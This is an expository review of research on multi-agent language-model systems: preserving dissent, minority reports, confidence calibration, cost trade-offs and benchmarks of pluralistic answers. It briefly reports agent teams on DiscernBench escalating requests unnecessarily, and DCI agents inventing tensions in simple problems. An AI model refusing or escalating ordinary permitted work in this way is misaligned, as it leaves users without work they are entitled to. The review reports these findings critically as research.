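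Some disagreements did not show up in the vote. In a cancer case, three agents chose the same answer but relied on incompatible rules for staging the disease. The agent that combined their opinions described this as a difference in terminology. A record of the reasons is therefore necessary even after a unanimous vote.

These rates depend on the auditor's judgement. Medical experts reviewed 400 of its findings across the ten categories. They rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had reported and found 6 failures among the 200 instances it had passed. For an uncommon failure, errors of that size could make the reported rate noticeably too high or too low. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise showing clinicians the vote distribution and the dissenters' reasons before they rely on a result.

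### Recording answers before and after discussion

In practice, if five agents are judging whether two drugs are safe to take together, for example, this means saving each agent's answer and reasons before it sees anyone else's, and asking each agent again in private after the discussion.

| Agents | Before discussion | In public afterwards | In private afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Safe | Safe | Safe |
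| D | Dangerous | Safe | Dangerous |
| E | Dangerous | Safe | Safe |

The final public vote is 5 to 0. The private answers show that D still disagrees, so the system can put D's reasons in a minority report. E has changed its answer, and the system should find out why. If E points to a trial that another agent disclosed, it may have had good reason to change. If E mentions only that the others agreed, its vote adds no new evidence. E's explanation may be inaccurate, but the system can check whether the trial exists and what it found.

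The private question should be a separate query. Mansuri and colleagues asked it separately because a model that has just given a public answer tends to give a private answer consistent with it. Asking each of five agents a private question at the end adds only 5 model calls to the 20 needed for their first answers and three rounds of discussion.

A record of first answers is not enough when every agent starts out wrong, as almost all of Li and colleagues' agents did. No one dissents at that point, and the deciding facts may count against the answer of the agent that knows them. Each agent should therefore list the facts it knows for and against its answer before the discussion. This matters especially for reasoning models, which tend to share only facts that support their answers. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared ledger of evidence, which would keep opposing facts available after the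 agents stop repeating them.

The ledger should also record where each fact came from, because a system that preserves every objection will preserve some that are false. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent false information and an opposing position, 58.9 per cent of the final outputs contained the false information.

### Disagreements without an answer key

Most of these measurements, like Pitre and colleagues' study of failed debates, need an answer key. The net correction rate counts moves towards the right answer, and the medical audit counts a minority as suppressed only if it was correct. Suppose an agent advised against surgery because it gave more weight to an elderly patient's comfort. If the answer key recommended surgery, overruling that agent would not count as a failure.

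For a question such as whether a city should expand its car-free streets, $\gamma$ and the threshold have no meaning. A researcher could still measure withholding and internalisation by comparing agents' public and private statements. But those rates would not show whether an agent changed its mind because it heard a good argument or because it conformed.

Wan and colleagues come closest to testing value disagreements, because people were divided on many of their questions. Their agents converged more than people do in real discussions of such issues. However, the researchers had assigned the agents' starting positions, so an agent that changed sides may only have stopped playing a role. The majority's final position matched the answer that the underlying model gave without discussion in 59 to 76 per cent of cases, which suggests some drift towards the model's default. On a factual question,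 the default might at least be more accurate than an assigned position, but nobody can check that on a question of values.

Recording the first answers is still useful here. If two agents first oppose more car-free streets and later support them, the system can give a councillor their original case and the argument that they say changed their minds. She can then judge whether that argument answers their objections.

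## Tests of AI systems built to keep or use dissent

A system that records its agents' disagreements can use them to correct its answer, to lower its stated confidence or to inform the reader. Researchers have tested the first two uses on questions with known answers and have mostly found modest gains. The evidence on informing the reader is weaker, because the researcher who tested the most complete system for writing minority reports did not give the reports to anyone who had a decision to make.

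### From private proposals to a decision packet

That system is Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), which Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, built from four copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with different instructions. The Framer defines the problem, the Explorer suggests unusual options, the Challenger looks for weaknesses and the Integrator combines ideas. Agents label each message as one of 14 kinds of move, such as a proposal or a challenge, and a shared workspace lists the disagreements that remain open. A session runs as follows:

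1. Each agent privately submits its view of the problem, its proposals, its concerns and its confidence.
2. The system merges duplicates and groups the proposals into at most five options.
3. The agents argue for and against each option and add evidence. They can introduce a new option only before the last round, and only if it has evidence behind it and differs materially from the others.
4. They revise or merge options and keep at most three finalists.
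5. Each agent scores the finalists against set criteria.
6. The session ends if one option leads by a fixed margin, has enough support or faces no fatal objection. Otherwise the agents return to step 3, for at most two rounds in all.
7. If there is still no winner, the system applies a series of fallback rules, starting with which option wins the most head-to-head comparisons.
8. The system writes a "decision packet".

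In step 5, the total for an option $o$ is

$$\text{Total}(o) = \sum_{j} w_j \sum_{d} s_{d,o,j}\, c_d\, e_d\, \phi_d$$

Here $s_{d,o,j}$ is agent $d$'s score for the option on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. The other terms are the agent's confidence, the strength of its evidence and its relevance to the subject. An agent with confidence 0.4 counts half as much as an otherwise identical agent with confidence 0.8, so a hesitant dissenter has little effect on the choice and depends on the minority report to record its view.

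The packet contains the chosen option and the reasons for it, the objections that nobody resolved, a minority report with the dissenters' reasoning and confidence, the next steps, and the conditions for reopening the decision. In Prakash's example, four engineers have three months to build a system that handles 100,000 events a second, processes each event exactly once and keeps a complete audit trail. The Explorer proposed a permanent ledger to which the software could only add records. The Framer suggested a looser requirement, under which a message may arrive twice as long as the software ignores the second copy. The Challenger objected that the ledger would be a huge job for a team of four and might overrun. An abbreviated version of the packet comes to this:

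| Part of the packet | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use Kafka, an existing system for passing messages between programs, and have the software ignore duplicates |
| Minority report | The ledger would be better for auditing but is impractical with this team and deadline |
| Conditions for reopening | The project turns out to need exactly-once delivery, traffic grows tenfold, or the team or the time shrinks |

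This minority report is weak because it concedes the majority's main point. The conditions for reconsidering the ledger don't include a larger team or a later deadline, which would be the obvious reasons to do so.

The system may also lose dissent when it compiles the report. In Prakash's pseudocode, the function that writes the report receives the finalists and the latest round of arguments, but not the private first proposals. The report could therefore omit an objection that an agent dropped before the latest round. Mansuri and colleagues found that agents often drop correct objections once they see that the majority disagrees.

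Conditions for reopening a decision are useful only if somebody notices when they are met. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes software that could do part of this monitoring. It records the premises behind a decision and who dissented, and flags the decision for review if anyone withdraws one of those premises.

### How the packets scored

Prakash compared DCI with four simpler systems on 45 tasks: ten in software architecture, ten in policy and five in each of five other categories. A language model gave each output an overall score from 1 to 10, with the identity of the system that produced it hidden.

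| System | All tasks | Hidden profiles | Competing valid positions | Routine decisions | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 8.24 | 9.56 | 8.15 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Single agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 8.87 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four answers, a judge picks one | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.68 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Self-consistency | 8.65 | 9.08 | 7.83 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.24 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

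DCI did best against unstructured debate. It scored 0.95 points higher on the 40 non-routine tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 1.54). About three fifths of that lead came from the ten architecture tasks, on which debate averaged only 5.78. On the other 30 tasks, DCI led by about half a point.

The single agent scored 0.60 points higher than DCI overall and about 0.36 points higher on the non-routine tasks. DCI beat it only on the five hidden-profile tasks, by 0.31 points. These tasks seem easier than the hidden profiles psychologists use, in which nobody starts with all the facts. The single agent received the full problem, as does every DCI agent in the pseudocode.

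On routine decisions, DCI did worse than every other system because its agents invented tensions in simple problems and wrote over-elaborate answers to questions with a clear solution. It also did poorly on tasks with competing valid positions, where a minority report ought to be most useful. It scored 8.15 on these, below the single agent and slightly below debate, although five tasks are too few to rank the systems reliably.

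The scores may not measure whether a minority report serves its purpose. The rubric covered completeness, reasoning, risks, trade-offs and how easily someone could act on the answer. The scorer was Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from the same company as the agents' model. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic rescored 20 of the outputs and also put DCI below the single agent and above debate. Prakash used no human scorers, and notes that AI judges may prefer the coherence of a single-author text. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two human raters made the same choice between a single-agent and a multi-agent answer on 110 of 120 queries, and AI judges agreed with either rater less than the raters agreed with each other.

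DCI produced a minority report in 98 per cent of sessions and the simpler systems produced none. The descriptions of the other systems include no step for writing such a report, so this difference shows that DCI follows its template. The single agent listed more warnings than DCI, with 7.3 objections and 10.5 risks per task compared with 3.8 and 4.3. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but it suggests that one agent, asked for the best case against its own recommendation, might write a useful minority report for a small fraction of the cost. Prakash did not test that, or whether people who read a packet made better decisions, and he concedes that readers may ignore the minority report.

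It is also unclear which parts of DCI matter. When Prakash removed the specialised roles, the labelled moves or the rules for reaching a decision, the average score stayed about the same or rose.

### What structured dissent costs

DCI used about 62 times as many tokens as the single agent and 25 times as many as unstructured debate. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers charge by the token. Agents have to read instructions and one another's messages at every stage, and the record grows as they go. Prakash's formula predicted about 80,000 tokens per session, a third of what the system used.

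If the total budget is fixed, all this reading leaves less room for thought. *PACE* (2026) expresses the loss as

$$B_{\text{eff}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{B - \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k}{K \cdot T}\right)$$

where $B$ is the total budget, $K$ the number of agents, $T$ the number of rounds and $C_k$ the tokens that agent $k$ spends on instructions and message history. Suppose the budget is 20,000 tokens and each agent's overhead is 1,000. A single agent has 19,000 tokens in which to reason. Four agents who talk for two rounds have 2,000 each per round. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) makes the same point about debate, where a large group spends most of a fixed budget on reading its members' messages.

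A fair test therefore gives both systems the same budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent with 1,000 thinking tokens answered 55.1 per cent of one set of multi-step questions correctly, while a chain of agents with the same budget answered 50.7 per cent correctly. With 100 tokens, the chain scored 46.2 per cent and the single agent 33.3 per cent, but the chain also wrote almost four times as many visible words, so the budgets were probably not equal in practice.

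A system can save compute by using deliberation only when its agents disagree. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a panel of three AI specialists that diagnose patients from clinical notes. If they agree, the system counts their votes, and if they don't, a further model arbitrates. This method scored 87.5 on a measure that penalises both missed and false diagnoses, and used 15,500 tokens per note. A plain majority vote scored 85.8 and used 6,300. Whether the extra 1.7 points justify using more than twice as many tokens depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. Sampling one model repeatedly was the least efficient method, using about 19,000 tokens to score barely higher than a single agent that used 1,900.

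### Choosing a draft instead of debating it

Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested whether deliberation improves on picking the best draft. For each of 270 questions, five small models drafted answers, and in the baseline GPT-4o chose one. Two alternatives left the choice to the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which either ranked the drafts or scored them on several criteria. In a third, agents defended the drafts in a debate and GPT-4o picked the winner. Kaushal and Singh counted a win for the baseline on 82.5 per cent of questions and for the debate on 13.8 per cent, although the debate used about two and a half times as many tokens. When the drafts disagreed most, the baseline won on 71.3 per cent of questions and the debate on 15.1 per cent.

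The gap is probably exaggerated. GPT-4o chose the baseline's answers and then judged them against the others, so it may only have repeated its earlier preference. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 78.1 per cent of the baseline's wins, which suggests that the preference was not just GPT-4o's. Even the debate ended with a judge choosing a draft, so the benchmark compares ways of selecting an answer and has little bearing on systems that merge drafts or report dissent. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that earlier research had not varied both team membership and the method of combining answers in one controlled design, which makes it hard to tell which one explains a result like this.

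### Overturning the majority

A system can also use dissent without showing it to anyone. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to decide when an outvoted agent is right. Three agents from different companies separately answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, then debated for two rounds. They ended split 2 to 1 on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those, about one in four.

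The program, Minority Sentinel, estimates the probability that the dissenter is right and overturns the vote if that probability exceeds a threshold. It uses 22 features of each debate. Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the dissenter kept its position, which side introduced new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes. GPT-4o supplies the other eight by checking, without the answer key, for things like gaps in the majority's logic and agents that changed sides without giving a reason. A standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees calculates the probability from these features. He and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the split questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the test fifth until they had a prediction for every question.

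They measured success by net gain, the number of right reversals minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all 1,754 questions.

| Rule for a 2 to 1 split | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Simpler statistical model, same features | 24 | 12 | +0.68 |
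| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |
| Perfect knowledge | 175 | 0 | +9.98 |

Minority Sentinel did better because it intervened rarely. GPT-4o rescued more correct dissenters, but overturned even more correct majorities. He et al. think this is because GPT-4o has the same blind spots as the debaters. Minority Sentinel also relies on GPT-4o, though less heavily. Removing GPT-4o's eight features reduced the gain to 1.43 points, and removing the ten features on how the agents argued reduced it to 1.14.

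The headline gain is probably too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they reported the gain. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points. The gain also varied widely by subject. On grade-school mathematics, all 11 reversals were right, perhaps because a dissenting agent that finds an arithmetic error can point to it. On common-sense questions, 3 of 5 were right.

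Minority Sentinel kept the majority's answer on 638 split questions, and the dissenter was right on 136 of them (21 per cent). There is therefore still a case for telling the user about a split, even when a system can correct the majority's answer.

Language models may be better at recognising when a minority is right if they check specific steps instead of judging a whole debate. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree and checks the points where it branches. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, this method chose the right answer 65 per cent of the time on grade-school mathematics and 82 per cent on competition problems. When the majority was right, it kept the majority's answer 97 and 92 per cent of the time, respectively.

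A much simpler rule can work if the agents mostly err in the same direction. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked whether other models' outputs were valid, and too often approved invalid ones. Under a majority vote, the largest error for any of the six models they checked was 14.8 per cent. When four votes were enough to reject an output, the largest error fell to 2.8 per cent.

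That rule would be harmful if the agents already raised too many alarms. *DiscernBench* (2026) tested teams of specialised agents that had to cooperate with a request, refuse it or escalate it to someone else. When escalation was unnecessary, the teams often escalated more than a single agent did, and a minority that wanted to escalate could override the rest. Before giving dissenters more power, a designer therefore has reason to check whether the agents tend to raise too many alarms or too few.

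### Adjusting the stated confidence

A less drastic use of dissent is to keep the majority's answer and report how likely it is to be right. Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, estimated this from the content of the disagreement. Five agents, all running Qwen3.5-27B with different instructions, answered 2,750 questions from four benchmarks without seeing one another's work. When they split, the model read their reasoning and scored six things:

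- how much evidence the two sides shared
- how much new information the minority introduced
- how sound the minority's argument was
- how certain the majority sounded
- how complex the reasoning was
- whether the sides diverged early, midway or only at the conclusion

A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that outputs a probability, combined these scores with the vote share. Jiang trained it on some questions from each benchmark and tested it on others.

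The vote share alone differed from actual accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average, while DiscoUQ's confidence differed by 3.6. DiscoUQ was also slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right one higher confidence about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the vote share. It did about equally well when Jiang trained it on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth, so the patterns it learned were not specific to one kind of question.

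When the vote is close, the content of a disagreement can help show whether the majority is right. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the majority was right in 84.6 per cent of the close votes that DiscoUQ rated with most confidence and 17.9 per cent of those it rated with least. A user could not have told these cases apart from the split alone. Sasahara and colleagues propose showing an estimate of reliability beside the vote count, and this would therefore work better if the estimate also used the agents' reasons. In Jiang's tests on one benchmark, however, the most useful score was how certain the majority sounded, not how good the minority's argument was.

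The strongest competitor to Jiang's DiscoUQ was a single model call that read all five responses and gave its own answer and confidence. Its confidence was off by 9.8 points on average, much less accurate than DiscoUQ's, but it was slightly better at separating right from wrong answers on the closest votes (0.736 against 0.711, where 0.5 is chance). It could also replace the majority's answer with a better one, which is more useful than a well-calibrated warning that the answer is wrong. When each system could decline questions to keep its accuracy on MMLU at 95 per cent, DiscoUQ could answer 65.6 per cent of the questions and the single call 91.2 per cent.

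A system can decline to answer when its runs disagree, without analysing the minority's argument. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents three times on the same multi-step questions and accepted an answer only when all three runs agreed. The accepted answers were right 87 to 88 per cent of the time, 6 to 14 percentage points better than a single run. But this left 38 to 46 per cent of the questions unanswered, for someone else to deal with.

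Agents that have read one another's messages need a different adjustment, because they may agree only by repeating one another. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for how the agents communicate. It lowers confidence when a consensus looks false, but does not penalise harmless variety.

### Keeping positions apart when there is no right answer

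Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, built the AI Council for pure conflicts of values, where neither correction nor calibration applies. The system is meant to show a policymaker which choices different values lead to. Three agents argue for three policy options. Seven evaluators, each instructed to prioritise something such as security or simplicity, then read the debate and rank the options without seeing one another's rankings.

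Sela ran 120 deliberations, half on child welfare and half on urban housing. When the same small model filled every role, the most popular option received an average of about 5.6 of the seven first-choice votes on child welfare and 4.5 on housing. When models from different developers filled the roles, the averages were 4.5 and 3.4. On housing, the single-model council chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs. The mixed council chose rent control in 15 of 35 runs, public housing in 12 and deregulation in 3, and tied in the other 5.

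The experiment can't fully establish Sela's claim that the lost agreement was artificial. One child welfare option offered families far more support than the others, so people with different values might well agree on it. Nobody compared the rankings with those of real stakeholders. The models behind the agents that argued for the options also changed, so the evaluators read different debates. A wider spread of positions doesn't guarantee better reasons for them either, since Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing models does not reliably preserve the evidence in a discussion.

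Sela checked whether evaluators were reasoning from their assigned values by having a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, score each evaluator's explanation for coherence without seeing the evaluator's ranking. Among the pairs of values that should conflict, only about half had two evaluators that both reasoned faithfully enough for their agreement or disagreement to be trustworthy.

Sela then weighted each evaluator's ranking by its coherence score. On child welfare this made the council less united, because several of the least coherent evaluators had sided with the majority. On housing it made the council slightly more united, because the two most coherent perspectives both tended to favour deregulation. The weighting also changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs, so whoever decides to weight by quality may be choosing the policy. The models that reason best about one set of values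 may also reason poorly about another. Sela recommends reporting the results with and without the weights, so that policymakers can see when the weights change the recommendation.

Sela's earlier designs, which let evaluators reconsider after reading criticism, failed. Evaluators who saw everyone else's critiques moved to whichever option nobody had criticised. Even one opposing argument could make them give up their position, but none changed its vote in ten runs when asked only to reread its own reasoning. Collecting rankings separately seems safer, at least for small models. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, found a related advantage in simulations of disaster response and other changing situations. Agents that shared information but decided for themselves explored more options and coped better with shocks.

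## Benchmarks of answers that cover the range of reasonable views

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, a benchmark for answers that set out several positions on a question of values. Such answers can't be checked against an answer key, so OvertonBench counts a view as covered if the people who hold it say that the answer represents them.

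### How OvertonBench scores an answer

The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States who mirrored the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They used 60 questions. Fifteen are about political issues such as gun control and tariffs. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of questions that people around the world have put to chatbots, and include "Is piracy theft?" and "Should children look after parents in their old age?" Each participant took three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. For each one, a participant did three things:

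1. wrote their own view in one to three sentences
2. rated answers from eight language models, on a scale from 1 to 5, for how fully each represented that view
3. voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike into clusters, choosing the number of clusters separately for each question. An answer covers a cluster's view if the cluster's members give it an average rating of at least 4. A model's score on a question is the share of clusters its answer covers, and its OvertonScore is the average of these scores over all questions. A weighted version counts each cluster in proportion to its size.

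Suppose 60 residents fall into three clusters by their views on whether their city should expand its car-free streets, and they rate three answers. The table gives each cluster's average rating for each answer.

| Answer | Expand broadly (36 people) | Expand with exemptions (15) | Keep current access (9) | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for expansion with some exemptions | 4.1 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 51/60 = 0.85 |
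| Says the city should balance everyone's needs | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the case for each of the three policies | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |

The second answer scores zero even though no cluster dislikes it much. Because the scoring rule uses averages, it also doesn't quite match Poole-Dayan and colleagues' formal definition, which requires only that a majority of a view's holders feel represented. If six of the nine opponents of expansion had given the third answer a 5 and the other three a 1, their average would be 3.7 and their view would count as uncovered, although two thirds of them felt fully represented.

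The eight models, all from 2024 and 2025, scored between 0.35 (Gemma 3-27B) and 0.42 (DeepSeek V3) after adjustment for question difficulty. Only Gemma's score differed from the average by more than chance could easily explain. The ranking depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and DeepSeek V3 last, but on the PRISM questions DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last.

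The weighted scores averaged 0.48. A model that covered only the largest cluster on every question would have scored 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower. They therefore often failed to satisfy even the people with the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that opinions of an answer may vary more within a large cluster, which would make it harder for the average rating to reach 4.

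A score of 0.39 is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would do. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a different benchmark, based on book reviews, that compares a model's outputs with an equal number of human ones. OvertonBench has no such comparison, but it does have a score for all eight models combined. If a cluster counts as covered whenever any of the models' answers satisfied it, the score rises to 0.69. Eight agents' drafts can therefore represent many more views than the best single draft. A merged answer might not do as well, because people who liked an answer devoted to their view might be less satisfied with one paragraph about it among several.

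### An automated judge

Surveys on this scale are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a participant's written view and their ratings of seven answers, then predicted their rating of the eighth. On the political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the seven known ratings.

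The reported rank correlation between the judge's scores for the models and the human scores is much more impressive, at 0.88. But the researchers calculated it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time with the judge's and keeping those of the other seven, which leaves most of the ranking fixed. If all eight models are ranked by the judge's scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Much of the discrepancy comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68.

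I would therefore be cautious about using the judge to choose between models with similar scores. The judge also needs some human ratings for every question, so it can score new models, but only on the existing questions.

### Coverage and perceived neutrality

The political questions in OvertonBench come from Model Slant, an earlier study in which people compared pairs of AI answers and judged which way the answers leaned. Poole-Dayan and colleagues could therefore compare coverage with perceived neutrality for seven models on the same 15 questions. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance more than a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general trade-off.

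The share of views an answer covers could still differ from its weighted score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit more for the sake of growth. In their example, 49 people wanted strict rules, 8 wanted no regulation and 3 wanted regulation that took account of the economic impact. Llama 4 Maverick's answer was to take "a balanced approach", which represented only the group of 3. The answer from o4-mini was to have strict rules, which represented the 49. Each answer covered one of the three views, but weighting by the number of people who held each view gave scores of 0.05 and 0.82.

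A compromise is itself a position, and few people in this case held it. A compromise answer may pass a check for party bias because it favours neither side, but people on both sides can still feel that it leaves out their views. o4-mini's answer isn't a good model for an Overton-style answer either, because it represented most people by taking their side and left out the opponents of regulation.

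An answer can do better on both measures by stating each side's case. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 7,434 people in the United States rated AI answers on 20 contested issues. Some of the answers, written by GPT-5.4, gave each side one short paragraph and ended with a sentence about the trade-offs. On a scale from 0 to 1, these received an average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side of each issue and 0.69 from the more liberal side. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers received 0.60 and 0.72. Answers that argued only for the reader's own side received about 0.75, only slightly more than the answers that presented both sides.

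Participants also rated whether an answer was fair, was biased and included their own view, and these ratings were strongly correlated. If people who feel included also tend to find an answer fair, there is no general conflict between coverage and perceived neutrality. The negative correlation in OvertonBench may reflect how those seven models wrote their answers more than a limit on what any answer could achieve.

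Some people object when an answer includes the other side's view. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* therefore criticises the OvertonScore for always improving as an answer adds views. That is true of the formula if everything else stays the same, but in OvertonBench's survey an added view could lower another group's rating below 4, so adding views may also lower the score.

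### Prompting, community models and training

Ordinary training already moves models some way towards broader answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the small model Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences. Each model answered 434 controversial yes-or-no questions five times. The original model mostly argued for yes or for no, and its answers to the same question often disagreed. The chat version's answers were more alike and about 11 times as long, and they were much more likely to present both sides, so variety that had been spread across several answers now appeared within single ones.

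This makes it harder to detect disagreement by sampling a model repeatedly. Five runs of a chat model may all give the same two-sided answer even though people are divided. OvertonBench comes closest to a later test of Lake and colleagues' finding, but it didn't compare models before and after such training. Its low scores suggest that presenting "both sides" can still leave out many of the views people hold.

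The simplest way to get a broader answer is to instruct the system to present the range of reasonable views, which takes almost no extra effort. Modular Pluralism, which Feng, Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead uses several models, each trained on text from a different community. Each model responds to the question, and another model summarises the responses in one answer. This makes it easier to control which perspectives are included, but someone has to choose the communities, the summariser can still omit a view, and every question requires running all the models.

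Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to do the whole job without a special instruction. Their method, OP-GRPO, starts from a dataset of social situations, each with at least five different perspectives. The model first learns the format from 16,000 example answers. Then it writes several answers to each question, software scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Each answer's score has three parts:

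$$\text{Score} = w_C\, C + w_U\, U + F$$

Here $C$ is coverage, the share of the dataset's perspectives that appear in the answer, $U$ is uniqueness, the share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct, and $F$ is a small reward for the right format. The weights $w_C$ and $w_U$ set how much coverage and uniqueness count. Coverage can contribute up to 1.5 points, uniqueness 0.3 and format 0.2. To measure coverage, a similarity model pairs each perspective in the answer with at most one in the dataset. Without this one-to-one rule, a single general sentence could count as several views.

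Suppose the dataset lists five perspectives and the model lists six. Three of the model's six match the dataset, one repeats another in different words, and two are invented views that nobody holds. Coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 5/6. If the model replaces the repeated perspective with a third invented one, coverage stays at 3/5 and uniqueness rises to 1, so the reward penalises repetition but not invention.

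Fu and colleagues compared the trained models with larger models prompted to give several views, and with their own version of Modular Pluralism, which combined six community models. One of the two main tests used held-out questions from their own dataset, and a separate model estimated how strongly each answer implied the listed perspectives. The other was an adapted version of OvertonBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

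| System | Match with listed perspectives (0 to 100) | Coverage on adapted OvertonBench (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved both small models on both tests, but the trained models had a large lead over the other systems only on questions like those in the training data. On the outside benchmark, GPT-5.4 with a prompt did best, and the trained 3B model scored below Modular Pluralism. Special training could therefore help a designer who has to run a small model a good deal, but it may add little for one who can use a strong model.

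The first test may also favour OP-GRPO for reasons unrelated to breadth. It uses natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one text implies another. Poole-Dayan tried this approach early in the OvertonBench project and abandoned it because it broke down on long texts and on sentences with several claims. The prompted models in Fu and colleagues' comparison wrote longer answers than the trained ones, so the test may have missed some of the views in those answers.

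### Length, invented views and small clusters

An answer that lists more positions is more likely to match somebody's view, so a coverage score rewards length unless something else penalizes it. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, the model's answers kept getting longer during training. With the reward, their length levelled off and coverage was about the same, because the extra text had mostly been repetition.

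However, a uniqueness reward doesn't limit the number of distinct positions. A fairer comparison would give every system the same number of words, much as Boehmer and colleagues did with their slates. A designer could then see how many people feel represented by an answer short enough that a busy reader might finish it.

The OvertonScore does not penalize invented views either, because it measures coverage but not validity. An answer that covers all three views on car-free streets and adds seven that no resident holds or would defend can still score 1, although its validity is only 0.3. The benchmark's participants could also help identify invented views by marking any position in an answer that they think no reasonable person would defend.

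These benchmarks can also rely too much on machine-written views. A chatbot wrote the original perspectives behind Fu and colleagues' dataset, and human annotators then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the perspectives may lean towards the values of majority groups. A model could match all of them and still miss a view that the chatbot did not generate.

Language models aren't reliable at counting views either. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested them on identifying distinct opinions in arguments, and they often overcounted. They also had trouble with concessions, such as "car-free streets may help cafés, but they make life harder for delivery drivers". A judge that makes these mistakes could credit an answer with a view that the answer mentions only to reject it.

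A survey with about 60 people per question will miss some real minorities. If 2 people in 100 hold a view, a random sample of 60 has roughly a 30 per cent chance of including none of them. When the sample does include one, the algorithm still has to classify that person's votes as either a separate view or a small variation on everyone else's.

OvertonBench sometimes seems to divide people into too many clusters. On a question about gay conversion therapy, it divided the participants into 13. The published scores imply that two clusters contained about 50 of the 61 people and the other 11 contained one person each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer satisfied only the two large clusters, so it scored 0.15 unweighted and 0.82 weighted by cluster size. Across the benchmark, people agreed with 85 per cent of the statements they voted on from their own cluster and 49 per cent of those from other clusters,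 so many of the views overlap. Reporting both scores helps, but neither can show whether a one-person cluster is a neglected minority or noise.

The PluralEval benchmark, introduced in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada et al., 2026), takes people's views from existing discussions instead of survey answers. It breaks crowd responses into separate claims, and a language model checks which of them an AI answer expresses. This can show exactly which claim is missing, which an OvertonBench rating can't. But even when an answer expresses a claim, the people who make that claim may still not feel well represented.

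Mundada and colleagues also found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed their own. People often reveal their opinion in how they phrase a question, so an Overton-style system that covers the range well when asked a neutral question may leave out the opposing case for the user who most needs to see it. In a multi-agent system, a designer could reduce this risk by removing the user's opinion before the agents see the question, unless they need it to understand the request.

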